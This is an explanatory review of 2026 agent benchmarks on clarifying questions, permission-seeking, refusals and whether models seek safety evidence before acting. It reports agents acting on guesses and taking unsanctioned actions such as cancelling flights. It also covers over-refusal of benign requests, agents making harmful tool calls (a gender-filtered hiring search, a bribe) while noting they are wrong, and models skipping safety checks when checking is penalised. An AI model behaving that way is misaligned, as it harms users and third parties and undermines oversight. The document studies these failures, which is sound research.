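Many researchers report recall, the share of needed questions that the agent asks, and precision, the share of its questions that were needed. Precision looks better than it should if every task in the test has something missing. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) also measures how often the right question helps the agent advance.

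### Agents that can pause to ask

For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 database and programming tasks and removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The AI agents could pause at any time to question a simulated colleague, who answered only relevant questions.

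| Model | Recall, database tasks | Precision, database tasks | Recall, programming | Precision, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |

When given all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 percent of the database tasks within three attempts, but it solved 39 percent when it had to ask for what was missing. Its precision score is also inflated, because every task required several questions.

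AI agents that guess what a user means can look competent when they guess correctly. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), reviewers examined 78 successful runs on tasks where an agent had to work out which item the user meant. In 69 of them, the agent chose while at least two readings of the request still pointed to different items. The agent received a clarifying reply before choosing in only three. Similarly, a bank analyst who closes an alert on a hunch looks competent if the customer turns out to be honest.

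More recent models have the same trouble. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users reworded 74 computer tasks, often leaving out information. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, completed 44 percent of the requirements on average, compared with 69 percent under the original instructions. The models could ask up to five questions per task, but only 24 percent of their 609 questions concerned something the user had omitted. Poor questioning explains only part of the drop, since the models often understood what the user wanted but still made mistakes in carrying it out.

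Another reason to ask is to get permission. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, showed ten models a proposed action, such as deleting a file, and compared their choices with those of three computer science students. Individual models would have gone ahead in 20 to 59 percent of the cases where the students wouldn't have, and held back in 19 to 29 percent of the cases where the students would have acted. These figures are rough because the students often disagreed with each other.

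All ten models asked even less often when they had to do the tasks themselves. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5 percent of its judgments on paper, but ended only 4.2 percent of its working sessions with a question. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear, but a developer shouldn't rely on a model's own account of when it would ask.

Models also need to notice a problem before they act. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should have stopped to ask or refuse. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs. Some agents canceled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

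### Telling a model to ask

A developer's easiest remedy is to add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested this on 13 models in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They kept the requests the same but instructed each model to answer directly, refuse anything unsafe, ask when the user's intent was unclear, or follow one of five other priorities.

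Models instructed to clarify asked for clarification in 47.4 percent of their responses, compared with 32.3 percent under the other instructions. But they didn't get better at refusing the right requests. Their average d′, which here compares refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of safe ones, was 2.28 under the instruction to clarify and 2.46 under the instruction to answer. A model that wrongly refuses 5 percent of safe requests would refuse 74 percent of unsafe ones at the first value and 79 percent at the second.

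That gap was small and varied between models. Across all the instructions, the wording affected how willing the models were to refuse much more than how well they told safe requests from unsafe ones. More detailed instructions also mainly led to more refusals. The developer hopes for the third row of the table above but gets something like the second.

The study counted a clarifying question simply as a non-refusal, so it doesn't show whether the extra questions went to the right users. It also tested the three frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, on only 28 to 30 requests each, so its main result depends on the ten open-weight models.

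Tests that do score the questions have similar results, though. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, the best agent asked for just 44.3 percent of the information that only the user could provide. Adding a separate clarification step raised that share and the success rate but lowered precision.

Some models ask questions even when they have apparently understood the request. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) looked at the internal activity of models that asked needless questions. In four model families, the activity indicated a clear request almost as strongly as when the model went ahead without asking. Needless questions mostly reflected real uncertainty in only one family, Phi-4. So a question from an agent is weak evidence that it has noticed anything odd.

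Training seems more promising than instructions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a fairly small model for asking needed questions and avoiding irrelevant ones. The model improved at both and completed more tasks, and the gains carried over between database work and programming. But it was learning to find gaps in technical specifications, which may be quite different from learning to notice a money launderer.

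### What an honest explanation changes

Most of these questions concern what the user wants. In April, *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) introduced CarryOnBench, which concerns why the user wants it. It uses 398 requests that look harmful but have an innocent purpose. In one, the user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and later explains that she is taking a marketing course. Simulated users continued the exchanges in various ways, producing 5,970 conversations for comparing the behavior of 14 models.

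For each request, the researchers drew up a checklist of the harmless information that would serve the user's real purpose, with 18 items on average. They then measured how much of it each model supplied:

| Condition | Share supplied, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| First answer, with no explanation | 10.5–37.6% |
| Purpose included in the first message | 25–72% |
| Purpose explained later in the conversation | 37.0–75.2% |
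| Longer conversation with no explanation | 15.3–49.6% |

Thirteen of the 14 models supplied more when the user explained herself later in the conversation than when she stated her purpose at the start. This is partly because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to cover items, but the last row shows that length alone had a much smaller effect. Stating a legitimate purpose helped most. Users who only complained about a refusal got less than the average response.

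With the explanations, the share of conversations containing a harmful answer rose from 7.9 to 12.2 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 4.3 to 22.4 percent for GPT-5.4, and from 9.4 to 65 percent for Qwen3-Next-80B. More answers mean more opportunities to give a harmful one, but harmfulness rose less in the conversations without an explanation. Conversations that began with a flat refusal ended up about as harmful as the rest.

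After users explained their reasons, Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied 50 percent of the useful information, up from 20 percent, with only a small increase in harmful answers. A model can therefore respond to a user's reasons without becoming much more likely to give harmful answers. Qwen3-Next-80B was the most helpful model after an explanation, but its harmful answers also increased the most.

CarryOnBench can't show how well an explanation separates honest users from dishonest ones, because all its users are honest. A model that believed everyone would score very well on helpfulness. The users also volunteer their reasons, so the benchmark doesn't reward models for asking. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), models gave more help with tasks that were worded innocently than with openly malicious ones, which suggests that a false explanation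 could mislead them too. It is unknown how many launderers would have a satisfactory answer.

### Wrongs that are visible without asking

An agent can recognize some requests as wrong without needing an explanation. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 108 such requests, phrased as ordinary office work. In one, a user wants the hiring system to show only male candidates and wants the reason kept off the record. The software tools were all neutral; the one that can filter out women, for example, can also filter applicants by qualifications.

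The 30 models carried out the harmful action in 13.64 percent of trials on average under a plain system prompt, and in 2.76 percent when the prompt also told them to weigh requests carefully and refuse unethical ones. The rates varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 never made a substantive tool call in 6,480 trials each, while Qwen3-14B made one in nearly half of its trials. Nearly all the substantive tool calls were harmful.

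A model that refused everything would also get a perfect score, so the researchers matched 11 of the harmful requests with legitimate tasks that used the same operations. Models completed 82.8 percent of the legitimate tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 of its legitimate trials and carried out none of the harmful counterparts. Eleven pairs is a small sample, but it shows that a model can tell these cases apart without questioning anyone.

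The model objected but went ahead anyway in about one in twelve of the substantive calls. Qwen3-14B tried to pay a bribe while saying it was illegal. This is hardly willful blindness, since the model had stated the relevant fact. Liu and colleagues found something similar in tasks where the problem emerged partway through. In 74 percent of the failures, the agent had already received the warning sign from one of its tools and carried on.

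*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) comes closer to testing willful blindness. Four models had to decide whether to launch a product, such as a fraud detection system, and could first look at evidence about its safety. Claude Opus 4.8 looked at the evidence in 96 percent of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72 percent, GPT-5.5 in 68 percent and o3 in 48 percent.

A follow-up with 50 scenarios tested what discouraged the models from looking. All four always looked when doing so lost them no points and created no duties. When looking lost them 60 points, against a reward of 100 for a successful launch, they looked between 18 and 72 percent of the time. A duty to fix any problem they found had much less effect. With that duty but no point deduction, o3 looked 86 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 looked 96 percent of the time.

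The models mostly seemed to be saving effort, unlike the account manager, who avoids the till records because she would have to act on them. But o3's rate fell to 40 percent when a finding might also delay or cancel the launch, which looks more like the behavior of a bank that fears losing the customer. The tests were artificial games with stated prices, and the reasons a model gives may not be the real cause of its choice.

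### Which duties could a model carry out?

The rule against pretending is the easiest of the three to test. A developer can put a clear sign of fraud in a file that the task requires the agent to open, then see whether the agent opens it and whether it stops. Several models already do well when the wrongdoing is obvious from the request itself. Tafveez's results suggest that developers should also avoid penalizing agents for checking, for instance by not counting the time spent on checks against an agent's score in training.

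A red-flag rule that relies on a model's own judgment is much less reliable. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) compared harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same tasks, and found that models often treated an ambiguous request differently after a small change in wording. Two users with the same four companies and the same $9,500 limit might therefore get different treatment because one phrased the request more smoothly.

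Written flags would help with this. When Pochampally gave three models explicit rules about when to ask, the models followed them with 97 to 100 percent accuracy. A developer could probably get an agent to ask questions whenever someone requests that transfers be kept below a reporting threshold. The agent would still have to rely on its own judgment for signs that nobody had thought to list.

The same result suggests that models could easily obey a purpose rule, because "ask before forming any company" takes no judgment. It is less clear that the answers would help much. Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask a clarifying question, but this wasn't enough to make up for what users had left out of their requests. CarryOnBench found large benefits from explanations, but it tested only requests that models had initially answered poorly because they looked harmful. On that evidence, an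 agent should ask about purpose when it would otherwise refuse, but an honest user gains little from having to explain a request that the agent would have carried out anyway.
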